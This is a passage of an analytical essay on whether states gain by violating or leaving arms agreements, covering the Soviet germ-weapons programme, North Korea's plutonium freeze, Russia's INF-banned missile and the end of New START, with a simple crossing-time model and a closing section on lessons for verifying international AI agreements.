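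The Soviet Union won no territory, concession or war with its biological weapons. It could not threaten anyone with them, and it never fought the kind of war in which surprise might have mattered. The program killed dozens of Soviet citizens and kept some of the country's best scientists hidden from the rest of the world. The Soviet Union also faced very few consequences for being caught. Russia has suffered the clearest political loss. Three decades later, it cannot convince other governments that the work has stopped, and it will not open its laboratories to inspections that might convince them.

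## North Korea, the INF Treaty and New START as further tests

People may remember the naval treaties, the test moratorium and the germ weapons ban partly because Japan lost its war and the Soviet Union fell apart. Relying on such famous failures could make breaking an agreement look less likely to succeed than it is. In three more recent cases, the state that broke or left the agreement had a better chance of gaining. North Korea cheated on a nuclear freeze and now has a nuclear arsenal. Russia fielded a missile banned by the INF Treaty years before the United States had one to match it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving both countries free to add more.

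### How the choice of cases affects the answer

An earlier study by the National Institute for Public Policy, which is sceptical of arms control, covered four violations, those of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union with its radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea. In the institute's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), the record of a symposium, the former Pentagon official Susan Koch says that only the radar case ended well, because the Soviet Union admitted the breach and dismantled enough of the radar to make it useless.

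Koch was judging the outcome for the states that tried to enforce the terms. Most of the violators did not do well either, and only North Korea kept what it had gained. Germany gained a great deal for a few years and then lost those gains in a world war, an invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and the Soviet Union gave up its radar.

Koch concedes that the sample may look skewed because the study covered only violations, but replies that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. That may be true, but it doesn't show how often states gain by cheating.

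No list of cases can include violations that nobody discovered. Violators probably gained few concessions from them, as with the Soviet germ weapons, but they may have gained a military advantage that they never had occasion to use.

The three agreements examined here were also chosen deliberately, because the violator or withdrawing state looked likely to gain. They can therefore show that such gains are possible, but not how common they are.

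### North Korea's plutonium freeze

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five bombs. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have separated enough for one or two more from earlier fuel. The United States considered bombing the site, but in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

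North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor, the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, and construction of two much larger reactors. The rods went into sealed storage monitored by international inspectors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material.

The plutonium freeze held for eight years, during which the small reactor could otherwise have made about six kilograms of plutonium a year. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the two larger reactors, once finished, could have made about 275 kilograms a year, enough for some 50 bombs. Those reactors decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed them.

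Uranium offered another route to a bomb. Centrifuges can enrich it inside an ordinary-looking building, with no reactor for satellites to detect. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned it. North Korea obtained centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf put the number at nearly two dozen, enough to copy but far too few to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. North Korea also tried to buy large quantities of the aluminium tubing that centrifuges need.

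In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials about the uranium enrichment programme. His delegation understood them to have admitted it, but North Korea later denied doing so. The CIA told Congress the next month that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. By 2007 American intelligence had only moderate confidence that the effort was continuing. The doubts ended in November 2010, when North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The Americans had been right in 2002 about what North Korea was trying to build, but had probably expected it too soon.

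The agreement collapsed within three months of the meeting with Kelly. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea removed the inspectors' seals and cameras in December and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 North Korea, already a violator through its uranium work, announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it owed only one day because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it with a day left to run.

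The other side had also fallen behind on its promises. Workers poured the first concrete for the two power reactors only in August 2002, too late to finish them on time.

### Two readings of the collapse

On one reading, North Korea profited from cheating. It received fuel oil for eight years, avoided an American attack and kept its fuel rods, while secretly starting a second route to the bomb. Koch argues that the threat of force persuaded North Korea to sign, and that the United States then moved from threats to political and economic inducements. North Korea therefore had less to fear from being caught.

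The other reading puts more weight on how the agreement ended. In 2002 the centrifuge programme had not, as far as anyone knows, produced enough uranium for a bomb. Plutonium was much easier to get, and only the agreement kept North Korea from using it. Once the inspectors had gone, North Korea restarted the small reactor and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. On 9 October 2006 it exploded its first nuclear device, which used plutonium, the material the agreement had frozen. The yield was under a kiloton, well below what North Korea had told China to expect.

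The second reading explains the first bomb better. American officials had good reason to object to the uranium work, but stopping the oil gave North Korea an excuse to release its fuel rods, which were far more dangerous in the short run. The United States could not secure the rods without a new agreement or a war. Keeping the freeze while negotiating over uranium would probably have delayed the first test by some years, though North Korea might still have built a uranium bomb later. The first reading cannot be dismissed, because enrichment has since let North Korea build far more weapons than its one small reactor could have supplied.

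When the freeze ended, North Korea was therefore well placed to build nuclear weapons. It had perhaps one or two bombs' worth of separated plutonium, and the spent fuel rods gave it a quick way to get enough for several more. Within four years it had tested a weapon, and it has carried out five more tests since, the last in 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that it had about 50 warheads in January 2025.

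By 2002, North Korea was behind where it would have been without an agreement. It had given up eight years of production from the small reactor and, as it turned out, all production from the larger ones. It still gained a lasting lead over South Korea, which has built no nuclear weapons, so there is no crossing time to measure.

### Why a small arsenal was enough

North Korea's arsenal is tiny by Cold War standards. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026. North Korea's 50 or so would be about half of one per cent of that total.

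North Korea's leaders want to make an attack on them too dangerous to attempt. For that they need a reasonable chance that a few warheads would survive and reach Seoul, Tokyo or an American base, so the ratio of their warheads to America's matters little. The United States had thousands of warheads before North Korea had any, and building another thousand would not have removed the danger. A navy that wants to win a battle, by contrast, needs enough ships to defeat the enemy's, so each new ship on the other side reduces the value of its own.

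The United States could therefore build more weapons than North Korea without undoing North Korea's gain. It has threatened retaliation, strengthened missile defences and imposed sanctions, but none of these took the weapons away. Koch says that North Korea's violations "continue unabated to this day".

It is harder to say how much safer the bombs have made North Korea. It already had artillery within range of Seoul in 1994, and fear of a devastating war was one reason the United States did not attack Yongbyon then, so the weapons may have added less protection than North Korea's leaders believe. The country also lost the two power reactors and has lived under UN sanctions since its first test. But if its leaders cared most about their own survival, as Koch thinks, they would probably consider these losses acceptable. North Korea is the clearest case of a violator ending up with a lasting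 gain, even though much of the material for its first bombs came from the part of the deal it had kept until the end.

### Russia's banned missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal because they are easier to track than truck-mounted launchers.

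Russia complained about the INF Treaty before breaking it. Edelman (2021), a former Pentagon official, describes the exchanges in *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSBA. In 2007 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted the missiles it banned in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, which the treaty did not bind. Gates replied, "You are on your own." The two countries invited others to join the treaty, but none did.

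Russia could have withdrawn from the INF Treaty with six months' notice. Instead it stayed in and began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had disguised the work by splitting the tests. It fired the missile to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then to a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test looked legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

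In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation, told the same symposium as Koch that American officials had known about the tests for years, and that after the accusation the government did little except talk until 2017. British, French and German officials were slow to agree that Russia had violated the treaty, because they feared it would collapse if they did. The United States left in August 2019, more than ten years after the first tests, a delay Ford called "disgracefully long".

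Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said that its range was within the limit. It also accused the United States of cheating, because American missile-defence launchers in Romania resembled launchers that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Edelman dismisses the Russian charges as an attempt to deflect attention. The launcher charge had some technical basis, since the United States used a launcher of that family to test a ground-launched Tomahawk soon after the treaty ended. But nobody has shown that it put Tomahawks in Romania.

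The war in Ukraine has since undermined Russia's denial. Ukrainian prosecutors told Reuters that a 9M729 fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres and killed five people near Lviv (Balmforth, 2026, *Exclusive-Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*). Independent specialists thought photographs of the debris showed a 9M729. The distance comes from Ukrainian officials, and Reuters could not confirm where the photographs came from, but the specialists' findings are consistent with the earlier American charge.

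### How long Russia's lead lasted

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First flight tests | 2008 | August 2019 |
| First unit equipped | early 2017 | December 2022 |
| Early deployments | four battalions in Russia by December 2018 | Philippines, from April 2024 |

When the INF Treaty ended, Russia was ahead in both testing and deploying the missiles it banned. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight months earlier, American intelligence had counted four Russian battalions with nearly 100 of these missiles, including spares. The United States had none in service. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested one, which suggests that technology was not the main obstacle.

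The first American unit received its launchers, called Typhon, three years and four months later. That was within the two-to-five-year window, but nearly six years after Russia's first deployment. Outsiders do not know whether Russia has added to its four battalions, so it is hard to say when, or whether, the United States matched Russia's numbers.

Location mattered at least as much. Russia can reach European capitals from its own territory, while the United States needs an ally to host its launchers. In July 2024 the United States announced it would send them to Germany (Judson 2024, *US to send Tomahawks, hypersonics, other long-range fires to Germany*). By May 2026 that plan was in trouble, and so was Germany's alternative of buying its own launchers, according to Höller (2026) in *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*. In October, Slayton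 (2026) reported in *The Army's main long-range missile battery in Europe fires new weapon* that an American unit in Europe had fired the Typhon system for the first time. Russia has therefore kept much of its lead in this class of weapon in Europe for seven years.

The Americans moved faster in Asia. They brought a Typhon missile launcher to Japan in September 2025, and China protested (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). In February 2026 they promised more launchers for the Philippines (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*), and that May the US Army fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon there (Chavez, 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*). Woody (2026) writes in *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* that the Army has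 been upgrading its missiles largely in response to China's. China never signed the INF Treaty and had built its missiles freely while the treaty restrained its two main rivals. By ending the treaty, the United States gained the freedom to respond.

Russia's lead looks smaller when other weapons are counted. The United States kept cruise missiles on ships and aircraft throughout, and a Tomahawk launched from the sea threatens a target near Moscow as much as one launched from land. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has only about 30 nuclear warheads for its 9M729 battalions, out of some 4,400 in its stockpile. Without the treaty, both countries might have kept hundreds or thousands of the missiles it banned, so Russia's violation undid only a small part of the disarmament.

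Russia has gained little politically from the 9M729 missile. After the American withdrawal, it declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, although by the American account it had already deployed the 9M729. It ended the moratorium in August 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine says that Russia fired the missile 23 times between that August and October, a small number compared with the many thousands of missiles and drones it has used in the war. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile analyst, suggested to Reuters that Russia might be using it because other sophisticated cruise missiles were scarce. Russia gained a useful weapon and a long lead in one category, but it also gave its neighbours a reason to arm, and several European members of NATO are trying to buy or develop long-range missiles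 of their own.

### The expiry of New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Inspections and data exchanges let each side check the other's forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped supplying data, but said it would respect the numerical limits.

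In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty ran out on 5 February 2026 without a deal. In a statement reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Trump called New START a badly negotiated treaty that Russia was "grossly" violating. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the State Department's arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno, who thought the limits no longer served the United States while another nuclear power was expanding its arsenal.

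Trump's charge fits Russia's refusal to supply data better than its warhead count. The State Department had found that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024, but had not gone far beyond it. DiNanno's objection would have applied even if Russia had complied perfectly. New START never bound China, which now has about 600 warheads according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

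Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia said it would stay within the old limits for the time being, but the United States rejected its offer to maintain them. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not holding talks on the subject. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that the Kremlin was still saying at the end of September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

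On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

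### Who could add warheads fastest

Both countries can deploy more warheads without building new ones, by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many each could add. The times in the last column combine its figures with those of Kristensen and colleagues.

| | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
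| Bombers | up to 800 weapons available | hundreds | hours to weeks |
| Submarines | 400–500 (800–900 at most) | 200–300 | months |
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 | up to several years |

Bombers are the fastest way to add warheads, but the end of New START changed little for them. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so either side could have loaded its bombers without exceeding the limit. The expiry matters more for submarines, where the United States could add about twice as many warheads as Russia over several months. Both countries would need much longer to add warheads to land-based missiles.

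These figures give the United States a modest advantage, but some experienced officials feared that Russia would have the advantage. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, favoured a one-year extension. She told senators that it would give the country time to prepare for China's build-up without a "rapid upload campaign" by Russia, as quoted in The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Whether her concern is justified depends on how quickly Russian crews could load extra warheads, which the estimates cannot settle. Both countries are behind schedule in replacing their old missiles, submarines or bombers. In May 2026, Russia's new Sarmat missile, due in 2018, made its first known successful flight in four years.

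The United States had made some preparations before New START expired. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The work could start in March 2026, less than a month after the expiry. This was lawful planning for the end of the limits, like Japan's ship designs of the 1930s, though reopening the tubes may take months or years.

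Neither side had much of a lead on that day. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the American total at about 1,770 deployed warheads, and their estimate for Russia is about 1,800. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 because they include weapons that the treaty did not count. The second measure, capability two to five years later, cannot be applied before February 2028. Neither government has won a visible concession by being free of the limits.

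It will also become harder to tell who is ahead. Russia last published its New START figures in September 2022, and analysts have since relied on satellite images, official statements and older data. They can count silos and submarines in the images, but not the warheads on each missile.

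## What decided who gained

New START expired too recently for anyone to judge who gained, but the other five cases can be compared. The table covers all six, and the United States was the main rival in each. For biological weapons, the starting point is the exposure of the Soviet programme between 1989 and 1992.

| | Japan: naval treaties | Soviet Union: test moratorium | Soviet Union: biological weapons | North Korea: plutonium freeze | Russia: INF Treaty | Russia and US: New START |
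|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Secret violation, then lawful withdrawal | Sudden resumption | Secret violation | Secret violation, then withdrawal | Secret violation, then US withdrawal | Expiry |
| Head start | Designs and ships timed for 1937 | Full test series ready | About 15 years of weapons work | Stored fuel rods, early work on uranium | Four missile battalions | Very little |
| Warning | Two years | Two days | None | About three months of open dispute | Public accusation five years earlier | Expiry date known |
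| Reserve capacity | US could build at least three times as fast | Large on both sides | Large on both sides, but US turned none to weapons | US far richer and already heavily armed | US larger, but needed allies to host missiles | US could load somewhat more warheads |
| Day the limit failed | US ahead about 10 to 7 | US ahead in warheads, Soviet Union in readiness | Soviet Union far ahead | Plutonium for one or two bombs at most | Russia ahead | About level |
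| Two to five years later | Similar ratio, but Japan ahead in carriers | Soviet Union ahead in heavy warheads, US in light ones | Most of the lead gone | First bomb tested | Russia still ahead in Europe | Too early |
| Result | Early conquests, then total defeat | No concession over Berlin | No concession, lasting distrust | A lasting deterrent, under sanctions | Small military gain, neighbours rearming | None yet |

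The size of a state's head start is a poor guide to what it finally gained. The Soviet biological weapons programme had the longest lead but gained nothing from it, while North Korea started with little more than a store of spent fuel and ended up with a nuclear arsenal.

### A simple model of the crossing time

Some simple arithmetic shows how long a lead in numbers can last. Suppose that on the day a limit fails, one side has a stock of weapons Sv and adds rv a year. Its rival has a stock Sc and adds nothing for a delay of d years, while it votes money and prepares its factories. It then adds rc a year. After t years the first side has Sv + rv × t, and the rival has Sc + rc × (t − d). The two are equal when

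t = (Sv − Sc + rc × d) / (rc − rv)

This is the crossing time. The formula works only if rc is larger than rv, since a rival that starts behind catches up only if it builds faster. The crossing time must also be at least d, which it always is if the first side starts ahead.

The naval race supplies rough numbers for a crossing time counted from December 1941. The count can't start when the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, because the United States was then ahead in total tonnage. Five years later Japan had a fleet of about a million tons. Its navy put the warships of the US Pacific Fleet at just over 900,000 tons, according to ibiblio. Japan planned to add 130,000 tons a year and credited American shipyards with well over three times its own capacity, so 400,000 tons a year is a cautious figure for the United States. The estimate also assumes that the large American ships ordered in 1940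 needed another year to arrive in numbers, and that all of them then went to the Pacific. In thousands of tons, the time for the US Pacific Fleet to match Japan's fleet is (1,000 − 900 + 400 × 1) / (400 − 130), or about 1.9 years, which puts the crossing in the autumn of 1943.

The assumed American rate is realistic. TIME's *Army & Navy* reported that American warship tonnage reached 2.2 million in mid-1943, 70 per cent more than in 1940. That is a gain of about 300,000 tons a year, after subtracting the 58 warships the navy lost and the 129 it transferred to other countries or duties.

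Changing the delay and the American building rate gives these crossing times, in years:

| American rate (tons a year) | Delay of six months | Delay of one year | Delay of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 400,000 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 800,000 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The American building rate matters most when it is close to Japan's. With a one-year delay, raising it from 200,000 to 400,000 tons a year brings the crossing forward by nearly two and a half years, but doubling it again saves only six more months. At 400,000 tons, halving the delay saves more time than doubling the rate, and no rate can bring about the crossing before the delay ends. Each extra year of delay at that rate postpones the crossing by about a year and a half, because Japan keeps building in the meantime.

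Cheating hardly affects the result. Japan's heavy cruisers exceeded their limits by about 11,000 tons, which would change the crossing time by about two weeks.

Real shipyards build up to full output gradually, not all at once after a fixed delay. In its annual report for 1941, the U.S. Navy listed 697 vessels under construction on 30 June. It had completed 79 in the previous twelve months, including 20 destroyers and 12 submarines but no carriers or cruisers. Two years later, according to TIME, American yards finished about as many vessels in one month as they had in the first year and a half of the programme. A government that looks only at how many ships it has ordered can therefore think it is safe a year or two too early.

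### Where the model fails

The model's assumption that the side with the larger stockpile wins is wrong when a small stockpile is enough. North Korea gained from a few dozen warheads, though it never came close to the American total.

It also assumes that the leader waits for its rival to catch up, which Japan did not do. On 1 November 1941 the navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, told other Japanese leaders that the navy had a very good chance of winning the opening operations and a battle with the American fleet. If the war went into a third year, he expected shortages of materials and weak industry to begin to hamper Japan, and he could not be confident of victory. A leading side that expects this has a reason to fight before it loses its lead, and it can also try to make the lead last longer. Zimm writes that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, wanted the attack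 on Pearl Harbor to immobilise the American fleet for at least six months. In the model, six more months of delay postpone the crossing by about nine months.

Once fighting starts, losses matter as much as construction. A June 1945 bulletin in the U.S. Navy's *Navy Department Library* estimates that Japan lost about 55 destroyers from the start of the war to the end of 1943, and announced only 23 new ones in that time. American submarines were also sinking so many merchant ships that Japan had to use much of its shipbuilding capacity for escorts. The United States was catching up partly by reducing Japan's building rate, but the formula treats the leader's rate as fixed.

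The model also does not suit an advantage that consists of knowledge. One successful Soviet test could settle a design question for good, and dozens more might add little, so knowledge did not build up at a steady yearly rate. Knowledge can also leak to rivals, as it did through the fallout from Soviet tests. But a rival that cannot run the same experiment may never catch up, however rich it is, and after 1963 the United States could no longer test very large warheads.

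### Five possible explanations

Reserve capacity best explains the naval race. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, estimates that the American economy was nearly five times the size of Japan's in 1938 and almost eight times in 1944. Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941 or some time in 1942, surprise, speed and military skill mattered more than economic strength, and Germany and Japan won great victories over richer enemies. After that, the larger economies could replace their losses and absorb their mistakes. *Why the Wealthy Won* (2014) likewise argues that economic factors mattered only once there had been time for them to take effect. Capacity also depends on a country's level of development, which *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004), a study of both world wars, finds explains most of the variation in how far countries mobilised. North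 Korea is the obvious exception to the reserve capacity explanation, since its economy is tiny and it kept its gain.

Preparing for the end of a limit clearly helped the Soviet Union in 1961, when it could start a full nuclear test series at once. Japan gained much less from its secret work on the *Yamato*, because the Americans still finished a new battleship first.

A state can also prepare while keeping an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, approached the 1972 treaty on missile defences. They expected American technology to prove superior eventually but doubted that Congress would soon pay for a large system, so they saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet deployment until the United States was ready to build. The treaty let the United States keep a working site, continue testing within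 limits and research new kinds of defence. Officials who shared Laird and Packard's views had also insisted on a withdrawal clause, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

Warning helps a government only if the government acts on it, which in the model means shortening the delay before it responds. The two days' notice in August 1961 left the United States no time to rebuild its Pacific test organisation, which fits the view that short warning favours the side that moves first. The INF case does not fit that view, because American officials had years of warning and it did not shorten the delay. The United States still had no comparable missile in service when the treaty ended.

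Secrecy limits what a state can do with a weapon. The Soviet biological arsenal could not deter anyone while it was hidden. But *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that if a state reveals a capability, the enemy may find a way to defeat it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the United States lost some of this ability and took years to recover it. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and the adversary may struggle to counter it.

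The Soviet test preparations of 1961 are the counterexample. They were also secret, but only had to stay hidden for a few weeks or months, and the Soviet Union could exploit them in full on the day it revealed them. Secrecy therefore hinders a violator that wants to influence its rivals for years much more than a state that is about to leave an agreement.

The last possible factor is whether a state can make a temporary lead permanent before its rivals respond. North Korea did so when it tested a bomb. Japan tried to do so by conquest, and the plan had some economic basis. Harrison calculates that when the Axis powers held the most territory, in 1942, the Allies had only 1.3 times their economic output, counting each territory at its 1938 level. But the Axis could not collect all that output, because incomes fell wherever it took control and resources became harder to extract. Meanwhile,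 American production soared.

A permanent lead may also bring little benefit. The 1963 treaty preserved the Soviet advantage in the heaviest warheads, but the United States still had more missiles and no pressing need for bombs that large.

Reserve capacity and permanence together seem to explain the cases best. Preparation and warning mostly determined the size of the initial gap and how long the rival took to start closing it. Reserve capacity then decided the outcome where numbers mattered and there was time to build. The clearest lasting gain went to a state that needed only a small arsenal and acquired it before anyone stopped it. Russia's missile fits this explanation less well. The United States had the capacity to match it but was slow to do so, partly because it could already reach the same targets from ships and aircraft.

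### The agreement or the economy

The United States was richer than its rival in each of these cases. It might have won the naval race even if there had been no treaties, or if Japan had kept them or cheated twice as much. Its victory therefore does not show that keeping an agreement is safe for a state with a smaller economy than the violator's.

Economic size does not explain the naval balance while the treaties were in force. The United States had nearly five times Japan's output but a fleet only about 1.4 times as large. The treaties limited the American advantage to nearly 1.6 to 1, and Congress had not paid for all the ships they allowed. Economic size began to matter once the United States decided to rearm. That political decision was a separate cause, which the usual phrase "the larger economy won" leaves out.

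A limit can also have no effect. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study of the period between the wars, Germany gave up little when it agreed in 1935 to hold its navy to 35 per cent of Britain's. Germany had so few ships that it would have needed many years to reach that figure even without an agreement. The limit had not reduced Germany's fleet by the time Hitler renounced it in 1939, so Germany gained no ships from its end, and the case provides little evidence about who gains when an agreement breaks down.

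Contests between more equal economies would be a better test. Greece and Turkey made a naval agreement in 1930 that required each to give the other six months' notice before ordering or starting to build a warship, and Turkey and the Soviet Union made a similar one in 1931. The study finds that both were still working when the Second World War began. The Soviet Union ended its agreement with Turkey in 1945, after the war had already changed both countries' positions. The Greek and Turkish agreement comes closer to such a test, but it held, so it cannot show who would have gained if it had failed.

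Six cases cannot show how likely a violator is to gain, or how much each of the five explanations contributes. Several causes were present in every case, and no two cases differ in only one of them. The cases are also not independent, since the United States was a party to all six and the Soviet Union or Russia was the other main party in four. They may reflect the habits of those two governments as much as anything general about arms agreements. The agency's researchers examined a much larger set of interwar agreements and warned that these could supply "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance".

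## How this history is used in the debate over AI agreements

Supporters and opponents of international limits on AI cite many of the same agreements. Opponents point to German and Soviet cheating, while supporters point to the scrapping of battleships in the 1920s and to nuclear inspections.

### The argument that cheats win

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on AI limits as Germany and the Soviet Union cheated on arms limits. They think China would welcome AI limits both because it could cheat and because it is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

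Germany and the Soviet Union both cheated, but Germany lost its gains in the war it started, and the Soviet Union gained nothing from its secret germ weapons. Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to punish them. Versailles is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of successful deception. North Korea's bomb and Russia's banned missile would have supported their argument better, because both countries kept the weapons they built.

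The claim that the United States would comply more strictly than its rival has better support than the examples offered for it. The American navy stayed below its treaty limits for years, and in 1961 officials held back lawful preparations for nuclear tests because they feared publicity. But most of this restraint came from tight budgets and politics, not the courts. After 1963 the United States showed that it could comply with a limit while staying ready for that limit to end.

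Dodge and Hochberg add that treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they covered, while violators went on learning. The test moratorium partly supports this claim, since the Americans lost much of their ability to conduct tests, but the germ weapons ban does not, because it allowed defensive research.

The argument that a limit favours whichever side is behind applies even if neither side cheats. The naval treaties helped Japan by holding back the United States, which had far more industry. Congress was already reluctant to pay for warships, so the treaties limited American shipbuilding less than they might have. American AI companies are already spending heavily, so a compute cap would hold them back much more.

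Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and access to cloud computing. They cite estimates that the West could keep control of these supplies for five to ten years. They also describe how badly the present controls leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services. These leaks are as much a problem for export controls as for a treaty, because both depend on knowing where the chips are. Only a treaty could give inspectors a right to look inside China.

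### Whether checking compliance is enough

Earlier studies drew more hopeful lessons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In an article the next year, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) described arms control as the exception among competing states, but found that states had sometimes limited weapons even during wars. Their work mainly concerned military uses of AI, not the compute used for training.

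Two other studies looked more closely at verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that governments could reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level they had managed before, if they first developed secure ways to inspect chips and started building an inspection system. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Dual-Use Technologies*, compared agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on exports, and stressed strong verification, effective enforcement and rules that can change with the technology.

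In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is less confident because he thinks solving one verification problem can make another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The same information would reveal how fast the country could expand its computing and how its best laboratories work.

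A government that fears its rival will use compliance checks to spy will restrict access, which leaves the rival less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then use this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

Daley's main historical example is the failure to ban underground nuclear tests. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert.

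The example supports his view that verification standards are political, but not the idea that demands keep rising. The Western powers wanted about 20 inspections in 1960, but by 1963 the United States was asking for only seven, partly because seismologists had become better at identifying earthquakes. Better monitoring had brought the two sides closer, but not close enough for a deal. The governments then agreed to ban only the tests they could detect from abroad.

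Daley doubts that anything can stop this spiral, so his remedies are meant to slow it. He wants monitoring equipment to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and he wants the inspected state to be able to check what the equipment has recorded. He also wants experts from both countries to test the methods together before negotiators take firm positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, but it took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

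Other supporters of a deal say it need not depend on trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce. Coe and Vaynman's formal model does not depend on trust either, but it requires that a violator lose something when its rival finds out.

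Violators of arms agreements have often lost little. The United States knew about Russia's missile tests for years before it responded effectively, and a senior defector's testimony about Soviet germ weapons led only to private protests. Daley therefore wants the parties to an AI agreement to settle penalties in advance, such as extra inspections or loss of access to each other's markets. He also wants monitoring to catch violations during training, because the violator can copy the model once it is finished.

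### Terms for violation and withdrawal

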